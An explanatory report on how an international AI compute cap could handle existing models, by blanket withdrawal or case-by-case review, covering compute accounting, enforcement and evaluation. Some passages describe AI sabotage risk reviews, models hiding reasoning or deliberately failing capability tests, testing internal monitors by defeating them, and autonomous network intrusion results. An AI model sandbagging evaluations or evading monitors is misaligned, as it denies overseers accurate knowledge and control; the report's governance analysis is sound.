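# Withdrawing every AI model trained above a compute cap, or reviewing each one

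## What a compute cap is and which existing models it would catch

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the amount of computation that may be used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Some proposals for an international agreement to slow or halt AI development depend on such a cap. The cap applies to future training, but if states set it below the level that leading developers have already passed, some models in daily use will have been trained with more computation than it allows. States must then decide in the agreement what happens to these models. They can withdraw all of them, or assess each one and withdraw only those that fail.

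### Training compute and why drafters cap it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP) and written as a power of ten. A standard approximation for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a large public database of AI models, lists the same figure. Each step in the exponent is a factor of ten, so a cap at 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times tighter than one at 10^26.

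Treaty drafters would rather limit dangerous capability directly, but no one can observe a model's capabilities until it exists. A developer can calculate the compute of a training run before starting it. Compute also tracks capability well enough to be useful. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) cites the link between training compute and scores on standard tests as one reason regulators use compute. Training a leading model also takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which inspectors can look for.

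That last argument comes from a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit which holds that superintelligent AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. The draft forbids any training run above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, which is further training of a model after its main run.

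A cap of 10^24 FLOP is low. By the estimates that Scher and colleagues use, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Neither was the largest model of its day. The draft justifies the low figure by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and that setting the limit too high could do enormous harm. Better algorithms and data also let developers get more out of the same compute each year, so a cap that looks strict at signing becomes less strict over time.

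The European Union's AI Act also uses a compute threshold, but crossing it doesn't force a developer to withdraw a model. The Act treats 10^25 FLOP as a sign that a general-purpose model may pose "systemic risks" and gives its developer extra duties. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use compute in this way, to identify the models that deserve a closer look, and then use evaluations and risk assessments to decide what to do about them. A cap goes further by making compute the deciding factor for new training. The two rules differ on whether it should also be the deciding factor for existing models.

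### Withdraw them all, or review each one

An above-cap model is one that exists when the agreement takes effect and was trained with more compute than the cap allows. Under blanket withdrawal, every such model goes out of use, whatever it can do, so the authority needs to establish only how much compute was used to train each model. A draft treaty from 2023 took this approach and would have banned even possessing such models.

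Under case-by-case review, reviewers examine each model above the same cap and decide separately whether it may stay in use. They rely mainly on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, including dangerous tasks such as cyberattacks. The agreement must also set a default outcome for any model on which no decision is reached. A default of withdrawal makes the review work much like a blanket rule with exceptions, while a default of continued use can leave a dangerous model running for as long as the argument lasts.

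States could also leave all existing models in use and apply the cap only to new training.

Withdrawing every model above the cap will take some safe models out of use. Review can make the same mistake, and it can also clear a dangerous model, which then stays in use. Scher and colleagues want to halt further advances while keeping "current, safe AI applications" available, which would require someone to decide which applications are safe.

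### How many models lie above the line

The number of models a cap would catch depends heavily on where it is set. In mid-2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, the cap in MIRI's draft. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP dates from about the same time, and its estimates for individual models give a rough idea of how many exceed 10^26.

| Cap | Existing models above it | Source | Date | Uncertainty |
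|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 50 to 100 | MIRI's Technical Governance Team | mid-2025 | The count is itself a range |
| 10^25 FLOP | 33 | Epoch AI | mid-2025 | Another 22 models may also be above the line |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | Epoch AI | mid-2025 | One estimate is speculative, and eight models on the list have no numerical estimate |

The models above 10^26 FLOP are Grok-3 and the later Grok 4, both from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Grok-3 is at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 is at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26, the largest training run publicly known.

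All of these counts are about eighteen months old, and such counts only go up. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. There is no comparable projection for a cap at 10^24, but anyone drafting such a cap in December 2026 should probably plan for more than a hundred models.

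Besides American models, the list at 10^25 includes Mistral Large 2 from France, Doubao-pro, GLM-4-Plus and Pangu Ultra from China, and Aramco Metabrain AI from Saudi Arabia. It also includes Llama 3.1-405B, which is open-weight, meaning Meta has published the trained parameters and anyone can copy and run them. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, the two models just above MIRI's line, are open-weight as well. A lower cap therefore adds more models, including some that no single company can recall.

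It is also hard to decide what counts as one model. Epoch AI counts main training runs. DeepSeek-R1 is a post-trained version of DeepSeek-V3, so the two count once, and the many variants that outsiders have made from Llama 3.1-405B are not counted. This is sensible for measuring trends, but a treaty has to decide about every derivative model, meaning any model made by further training another model or by training on another model's outputs. If each derivative needs its own file, the figures in the table are minimums, and the true numbers may be much higher. The counts also omit models that developers have never made public and, at levels far below the frontier, many public ones. In May 2025, Epoch AI thought at least 324 models were likely to exceed 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them met the notability test for the dataset behind its projections.

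Many developers do not publish their training compute. Where they publish enough about the model or the hardware, Epoch AI calculates a figure from that. Where they do not, it often works backwards from the model's scores on standard tests. Epoch AI checked this second method against models whose true compute is known, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. An error of that size hardly matters for Grok-3 under a cap of 10^24, but it matters a good deal for models near a cap. DeepSeek-V2 had a true figure of 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, exactly at MIRI's cap, and the method put it at 4.6 × 10^24. A model in the Llama-3 family with a true figure of 6.3 × 10^24 was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25, which would wrongly place it above a 10^25 cap. No state would accept the loss of a model on evidence like this, so even the blanket rule, which depends on a single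 number, requires developers' own records.

### What the 2026 disclosures change

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave figures on how the company's models have improved over time. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that, according to the disclosure, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance marks. Outsiders had generally assumed they took more. Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still be above that level, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Even so, Epoch AI's projection of 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by January 2027 now looks more likely to be too high than too low.

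The disclosure also weakens compute as a stand-in for capability. A 2026 Claude model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP used less than three times the compute of Llama 3.1-405B, from 2024, but the gap in ability is far wider than that ratio suggests. Kaplan attributes the efficiency to rapid progress in algorithms. Developers can also add a lot of capability after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In Kaplan's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical results at the end of pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than o3 in pretraining but scored lower on the index, 137 to 149. Companies measure pretraining on different data, so comparisons between them are loose, but the three Sonnet models come from one developer and show the same effect.

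IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone can miss capable models. Since June 2026 the company has recommended that regulation of large developers begin at 10^25. It expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because it believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. The proposal concerns oversight, and McCandlish did not suggest withdrawing models above 10^25.

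The LessWrong user backslashN called this "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute, since small, unmonitored clusters of chips may soon be enough to train something dangerous. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that with the algorithmic gains of 2026 a developer would still need about 10^26 to match it. If he is right, a cap at 10^24 is currently about a hundred times below what a developer would need. But these figures are one person's guesses, and the margin shrinks as algorithms improve.

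Either rule would miss a capable existing model trained below the cap, because both blanket withdrawal and review apply only to models above it. Among models above the cap, the weaker the link between compute and danger, the more models a blanket rule would withdraw needlessly. This is the best argument for reviewing models individually, provided the reviews can be done reliably.

### Where the politics stand in late 2026

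Support within the AI industry for some way to slow development has grown quickly. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they don't propose a cap. Their appeal to government reflects a problem described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), which is that a company slowing down alone would lose ground to its rivals.

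In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told CBS News that the exponential pace of AI progress was a warning sign (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning*, 2026). Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman also called for a slowdown. President Trump rejected the idea two days later (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He said the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes a divided Congress and judges major legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a serious incident.

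The United States and China have nonetheless begun to talk about AI. After a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The dialogue is meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington also hoped to exchange norms for testing large models, according to a Chinese television report, 凤凰卫视's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). Case-by-case review would need common testing norms. The Shenzhen summit, held on November 19 just after Washington had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, produced an agreement on "minimum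 guardrails", in the words of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

No international compute cap is in force as of December 2026, and the reported outcomes of these meetings include no negotiations on one. A clause on models above the cap would be part of an agreement that no one has publicly begun to negotiate.

### What the choice turns on

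The two rules differ in four ways. The first is administrative load, which under review grows with the number of models and derivatives on the list and with how thoroughly each is tested. The second is what developers have an incentive to understate, which is a model's abilities under review and its training compute under a cap. Developers hold the compute records, and McCandlish acknowledges that AI companies usually keep these figures secret from competitors. The third is what rival states must agree on, which is a number under a cap and the meaning of test results under review. The fourth is predictability, which covers whether a developer, government or hospital that depends on a model can tell in advance if it will still be available after the agreement takes effect, and how often that decision will be a mistake.

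## Carrying out a blanket withdrawal

The 2023 draft treaty is the clearest text for a blanket withdrawal. It would have obliged every member state to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, both civilian and military. No clause exempts models trained earlier, so keeping a copy of one would be illegal from the day the treaty took effect. The draft contains little on how a state would carry out the ban, so the authority responsible would have to work out the steps itself. Members must report where their large concentrations of chips are, but not which models they hold, and there is no timetable for shutting models down.

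### Setting the date and drawing up the list

The draft enters into force 60 days after the second state ratifies it, and 30 days after ratification for each state that joins later. A model could be illegal in two countries and on sale everywhere else. Treaties also bind states, which then need domestic laws to bind companies. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which applied that treaty to American firms. In discussing chips, they add that the US government can seize private property for public purposes if it pays appropriate compensation. The owners of withdrawn models would probably ask for compensation too.

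Sixty days is short notice for customers but ample time for a developer to publish a model's weights (its trained parameters), which no one can then recall. A drafter would be wise to freeze such releases from the day of signature.

The authority then needs a list of the models. An annex could name them, much as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the ships to be scrapped, but it would miss unreleased models, so the agreement needs to require developers to declare theirs. The EU already requires this for models above 10^25 FLOP. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of expecting to reach it, and must supply their compute estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Requiring the method is sensible because it gives inspectors something to check.

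The list also depends on what kind of model the rule covers. The 2023 draft defines AI so broadly that it would require withdrawing even a weather model above the cap. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are narrower. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A chess program or a weather model fails that test even at 10^24 FLOP. A speech transcriber passes because it produces text, so the Commission excludes it through a separate exception for models that can do only a narrow set of tasks. Applying that exception requires looking at what the model does, so a blanket rule limited to general-purpose models involves a little case-by-case judgment, though much less than a safety review.

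### Counting the compute

The European Commission describes two ways to estimate a model's training compute, one based on the model's architecture, such as the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, and one based on the hardware. Many large models now use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these the formula should count only the parameters used. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting 37 billion parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 3 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues use. An official who counted all 671 billion would get 6 × 10^25 and mistakenly withdraw the model under a cap of 10^25.

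The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed the run achieved. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for V3. If an inspector assumed that the chips ran at half their top speed for 8-bit arithmetic, the estimate would be about 10^25 FLOP, three times the true figure. Only the developer's logs show the true share, which is one reason to worry about false reporting.

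The definition of a FLOP also matters, because chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision. The 2023 draft counts 32-bit operations. Developers now do most training in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, so a literal reading would miss nearly all of it. Scher and colleagues use the raw total or the total in 16-bit equivalents, whichever is higher. A proposal on an AI forum instead gives each format a weight, with 1.0 for an 8-bit multiplication and 1.2 for a 16-bit one. A model trained with 9 × 10^23 operations in 16-bit format would be just under a 10^24 cap by Scher and colleagues' rule and just over it, at 1.08 × 10^24, by the weighted one. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in the backslashN thread, noted that even Anthropic's recent disclosure left it unclear what sort of FLOP the company meant.

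Deciding which computations belong to a model makes a much larger difference. Leaving out post-training would be a mistake. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan warns that limiting pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage that follows it, which has its own safety risks. Counting only the latest stage would be worse, because DeepSeek-R1 might then escape a cap that catches V3, the weaker model it was built on. The rounded estimates are 4 × 10^24 for R1 and 3 × 10^24 for V3, which leaves about 10^24 for R1's own training.

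The EU counts compute cumulatively, including pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The total for a smaller model distilled from a larger one (trained on its outputs) also includes the larger model's compute. The total for a quantized copy, which stores the parameters at lower precision to save memory, includes the original's compute too. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that such variants remain subject to the rules if the original was.

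The forum proposal goes further and counts everything in a model's "causal history" back to September 2021. This includes the base model, any model that may have generated some of the training data, and the models used to make those. A developer can avoid this accounting only by starting from random values and using data that provably existed before then.

Suppose a developer trains a small model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP on answers from DeepSeek-R1. The model's own training compute is far below any of the caps under discussion. The EU's treatment of distillation adds R1's 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which puts the model over a 10^24 cap. The causal-history rule counts at least as much, since it also includes any compute used to produce the rest of the training data.

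The strict rule closes the distillation loophole, but it would be impractical. Web text collected after 2022 contains a lot of chatbot output, and under a literal reading of the rule, a model trained on that text would inherit the compute of every chatbot involved. A cap of 10^24 would then cover almost any recent language model, however small. A workable rule would probably count only AI text that a developer deliberately generated or bought, and exempt AI text collected incidentally with the rest of the web.

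### What three different caps would withdraw

The following estimates count compute cumulatively for five well-known models. Scher and colleagues made the first three, and Epoch AI made the other two.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Cap at 10^24 | Cap at 10^25 | Cap at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | Withdrawn | Stays | Stays |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10^24 | Withdrawn | Stays | Stays |
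| gpt-oss-120B | about 5 × 10^24 | Withdrawn | Stays | Stays |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Withdrawn | Withdrawn | Stays |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Withdrawn | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |

The Claude models are harder to place. Kaplan said most of the 2026 releases used under 10^26 FLOP. According to backslashN, that figure includes post-training, and the disclosure put many of the models "considerably" lower. A cap of 10^26 would therefore leave most of the year's Claude models in use. IT之家 reports that Anthropic expects a threshold of 10^25 to cover more Claude models, so some must have used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, but outsiders can only guess which.

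Those guesses can be badly off. Nesov first estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure, he thought that versions 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below 10^26. An authority that had based its list on estimates like his first one would have withdrawn several models the rule was not meant to cover.

The list would also change over time. The 2023 draft has states review the cap at least once a year to keep pace with better algorithms. If they lowered it from 10^25 to 10^24, the two DeepSeek models and gpt-oss-120B would become illegal to possess. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body change thresholds immediately where delay is a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the member states' council approved it. In their draft a lower threshold restricts training, but combined with a ban on possession,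 the same power could immediately outlaw a hospital's software. A drafter should state whether a lower cap applies to models that developers trained lawfully under the old one.

### Ending public and internal use

Ending public access is the easy part of withdrawing a model whose weights the developer has kept private. Customers reach the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the developer's servers, and the developer can close both. The 2023 draft asks states to write emergency plans that include withdrawing API access, and to test those plans regularly. Cloud companies that offer the model under license must also switch it off, so the declaration should name every host.

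Internal use is harder to check because outsiders currently see little of it. AI companies use their own models to write code and to help develop the next generation, and a company could continue doing so after closing its public service. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several independent organizations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor how the company uses its models and compute. Evaluators with that access could also check whether staff had stopped using a withdrawn model, though Anthropic does not propose the plan for that purpose.

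### Sealing or deleting the weights

A ban on possession seems to require deleting the weights. Even giving them to an international agency for safekeeping could conflict with the 2023 draft, which also bans transfer. Yet the draft provides for an agency that studies powerful AI and could lift the cap once it has compelling evidence of safety, and it might well want to study the withdrawn models. The clause should state whether the agency may hold copies.

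Sealing a withdrawn model preserves its weights, which inspectors would need for comparison if they suspected that a new model was a modified copy. States could encrypt the sealed copies and divide the key among several governments, so that no government could restore a model alone.

A state might leave the agreement, which the 2023 draft allows on six months' notice, and use its sealed models again. Deletion is meant to prevent this by forcing the state to retrain the models, but for models near a low cap the delay is small. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP. At the same efficiency, a data center with 100,000 of them could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training computation in about eight and a half hours and Grok-3's in 54 days. A real project would take longer, since no run of that size goes perfectly and people must prepare the data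 and test the result. Still, if the large data centers remain, deleting a model of DeepSeek-V3's size gains little time, and controlling the chips matters much more.

### Derivative models

Withdrawing a model would achieve little if its derivatives stayed in use, because a lightly fine-tuned copy can do nearly everything the original can. Cumulative counting puts these copies over the cap too, because it includes the compute used to train the original. Inspectors who can examine a suspect model can also usually identify it as a copy by comparing its weights with the original's.

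Distilled models are harder to trace. Their weights may not resemble the larger model's, and the training records may be the only evidence of the link. A developer could also have the larger model generate a huge stock of answers before the deadline, then train a smaller model on them after the withdrawal. Scher and colleagues' draft requires the state to give inspectors access to all the training code and data before any training run above 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors could look for the stockpiled answers there, although text from a good model is hard to tell from other text.

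Companies also use some of their own models to train others. Nesov speculates in the backslashN thread that Claude Opus 4.8 may have been trained partly by distillation from the larger Mythos 5. If he is right, and if Mythos 5 took more than 10^26 FLOP, as he thinks likely, then Opus 4.8 would be below a 10^26 cap on its own training but above it under the EU's treatment of distillation. Whether customers could keep using Opus 4.8 would then depend on how the cap's rules counted distillation.

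Nesov also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI continue pretraining existing models, so that successive releases are stages of one long training run. If so, an earlier stage may be below the cap even when the latest is above it. The developer could then offer customers the earlier version, which would behave much like the withdrawn one.

### Giving users time to move

AI companies routinely retire old models, but they normally replace them with better ones. After a blanket withdrawal, the replacement would have to be a model trained below the cap, which would often be weaker. Businesses would have to redesign some products, and those in regulated fields might have to repeat their safety tests.

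Sixty days would not be enough for that. The EU allowed far more time for its rules on general-purpose models. Developers with models on the market before August 2, 2025, when the rules took effect, have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. That gives companies time to write documentation and assess risks while their models stay on sale. Two more years of full use would make less sense for models that states had just agreed were too risky to keep.

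A staged shutdown would ease the conflict. Developers could refuse new customers and end their own research use on the first day, then close general access after a few months. Ending their research use probably matters most for slowing AI development, and it doesn't inconvenience outside customers. The later comparison of mistakes covers how much users lose when a safe model is withdrawn.

### Proving that it was done

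No inspection can prove that a company has deleted every copy of a model. DeepSeek-V3's weights, for example, take up roughly 700 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Whistleblowers may reveal a hidden copy, and the 2023 draft protects them, but checking what the large data centers are running is more promising. Serving a big model to many users takes a large number of chips that would be hard to hide.

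Scher and colleagues' draft includes many of the measures needed to carry out a blanket withdrawal. Under the draft, every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips must be in a declared facility within 120 days. Inspectors can monitor these facilities with cameras and power readings, and they can rerun declared workloads to check the declarations. Rerunning workloads would help enforce a withdrawal because, if an operator claims to have run a permitted model, inspectors can run that model on a sample of the same inputs and see whether the outputs match. If inspectors can't get enough assurance, the chips must stay off.

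The draft uses this machinery against new training, though, and lets existing models keep running. According to the draft, detecting the creation of a new AI is much easier than verifying that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. Verifying a withdrawal falls between the two in difficulty, because inspectors need to know which model is running but not what it is being used for. One of the draft's simpler measures, connecting chips through slow cables, wouldn't help enforce a withdrawal, because it prevents large-scale training but still allows a finished model to answer questions.

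Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company log all of its compute in a database. Each entry would record the chip-hours, the user, the model and the type of work, including whether it served outside customers or the company's own staff. A withdrawn model should therefore disappear from the log after the deadline. They concede that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but think that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%. That may be accurate enough to measure how companies divide compute between research and other work, as they intend, but it is less reassuring for checking that a model has been withdrawn. For a company with 100,000 chips, 6% is 6,000 chips, and a single copy of DeepSeek-V3 can run on 16.

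Hardware might one day do some of this automatically. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, list "model locking" among the chip modifications that could restrict model deployment. They accept that some of their mechanisms, especially those that require modified hardware, are not ready for use. A withdrawal in the next few years would have to rely on inspectors and logs.

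### What a rule can reach once weights are public

Withdrawal works best for models that a few companies control. Once a developer has published a model's weights, copies run without contact with the developer, and there is no complete register of who has one, because people share, rename and modify the files. The developer can delete its own copy and take down the download page, but the other copies will still work. Scher and colleagues judge it infeasible to prevent people from using the many open-weight models above their cap.

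A state can still order companies that run the models on their own servers to stop, and order public repositories to remove the files. Most people and businesses use even open-weight models through such companies, which a state can locate and fine. These orders would end most ordinary use, since few customers would want to break the law and maintain their own hardware to keep an old model.

It can also keep the models out of large data centers, using the inspections described above. For smaller clusters, the rule depends on voluntary compliance and ordinary policing. The largest cluster that Scher and colleagues leave unmonitored is sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Together they have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, nearly twice what DeepSeek-V3's weights need. gpt-oss-120B can run on a single H100. A criminal group with modest funds could therefore keep using all three models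 that only the lowest cap covers.

Further training is the third thing a rule can restrict. Scher and colleagues apply their post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP to any model that existed before the agreement, because they think large modifications can be prevented even where use can't. At the speed they assume, 16 H100 chips would need about 73 days to reach that limit. Doing much more would take a long time or require a larger cluster, which inspectors should find. As worded, the limit applies to each training run. A drafter should make it cumulative so that a developer can't improve an old model through a series of runs that each stay below it.

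A case-by-case review has the same limits. If reviewers decided that gpt-oss-120B was too dangerous to stay in use, governments could enforce that decision on hosts, large data centers and the bigger training runs, but not on copies already on private machines. Governments would at least learn from the review which of the models they cannot recall are dangerous, and could prepare defenses against them. They would not learn this under a blanket rule, because models would be withdrawn without being tested.

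States outside the agreement are another gap, since a company there could host a withdrawn open-weight model for customers anywhere. Scher and colleagues would generally deny these states new AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and suggest that members could also stop them from renting chips remotely. These measures would limit how many customers a foreign host could serve but would not shut down the chips it already had.

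## The steps, staff and time needed to review models one at a time

Neither draft treaty discussed so far contains a procedure for reviewing existing models. A drafter who wants one can base it on the work of outside evaluators, who already examine leading models under voluntary agreements with the companies. Their work shows the steps fairly clearly and gives a rough idea of how long it would take to review a hundred models.

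### From the developer's file to the tests

A review would begin with a file from the developer. It should include the compute declaration that a blanket rule also needs, a list of every version in use and every company that hosts one, the developer's own test results, a description of the safeguards, and any known cases of misuse. Some open-weight models will have no developer willing to prepare a file. For those, the agency would have to write one itself or ask the companies that host the model.

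In February 2026 Anthropic gave such a file to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The file was a report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful actions that the model takes on its own. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared the full text, including five passages withheld from the public, and a draft of its own internal review. METR asked about more than two dozen points, some of which took several exchanges. After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. An agency should therefore allow time for questions and revisions.

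The agency would next sort the models into families so that it does not test near-identical versions separately. The natural way to group them is by pretrained base, which would put DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and their lightly fine-tuned copies in one family. Reviewers would test the most capable member thoroughly. If it passes, the weaker members can usually pass after a short check. If it fails, the weaker members need their own tests, because the dangerous ability may come from training they did not receive.

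The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body of leading developers, describes similar reasoning, in which developers often clear a new model by showing that it is broadly weaker than one they have already judged safe. This shortcut is unsafe for specialized models, because one trained mainly on biological data could do poorly on general tests and still be dangerous in its own field.

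Release dates are a poor basis for grouping models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra by September. The security company Irregular tested both on finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on the easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. A reviewer who had cleared GPT-6 Astra based on the older model's results would have made a serious mistake.

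Evaluators also need a non-public copy of the model with its safeguards off, because a model's refusal to help with a cyberattack doesn't show whether it could have carried one out. They should be able to fine-tune that copy as well. METR criticized Anthropic's evidence on whether Opus 4.6 could hide its reasoning, partly because Anthropic had not used further training to bring out that ability.

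Voluntary agreements don't guarantee this kind of access. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models in a later assessment at Anthropic. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the Opus 4.6 review, although METR reports that the company asked only for one minor point to be reworded. A treaty agency couldn't work on those terms. It would need a legal right of access to the model, records and staff, though the developer could keep trade secrets out of the published review. Access is easier with open-weight models, which evaluators can download and test as they like.

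### What the tests can establish

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests leading models before and after release. For one demanding capability evaluation, it built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and had OpenAI's models try to break into it without human help. Earlier networks of this kind contained a planted weakness, but Zero Energy had none, so the models had to find their own way in (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

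GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits of the test. The network had automated defenses but no security staff to respond to an attack, and it was smaller than most corporate networks. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a defended company unnoticed.

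For a reviewer, though, the failures are harder to interpret than the successes. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs show that it can attack a hardened network under those conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's runs are much weaker evidence that it can't, because, as the institute acknowledges, the model might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts. A model may also fail deliberately. Before clearing a model, reviewers should therefore want to see it fall well short of the dangerous task, even with several times the usual budget.

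### Safeguards, verdict and appeal

A model that fails the capability tests may still be acceptable if its safeguards are strong enough. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off. OpenAI then released the model with tighter safeguards, and vets customers who want fewer restrictions. A reviewer would withdraw the model if only raw ability mattered, but might not if the safeguards were considered too. The drafter has to decide whether reviewers should consider safeguards. They can't reasonably do so for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away.

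Evaluators can test safeguards by trying to defeat them. METR has done this with the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their AI agents internally. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, a programming tool, from 10% of activity to nearly all of it. An agency could make a change like that a condition of continued use and set a date by which inspectors would check it.

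The agency would then clear the model, clear it with conditions or withdraw it, and give written reasons. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to separate the people who run the tests from those who make the decision, so that commercial pressure doesn't affect the technical findings. An international agency would also face pressure from governments, and its members would have to agree on who votes.

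They also need to set the threshold in advance. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The models would stay in use under a clause based on actual risk, but might be withdrawn under one based on the warning threshold.

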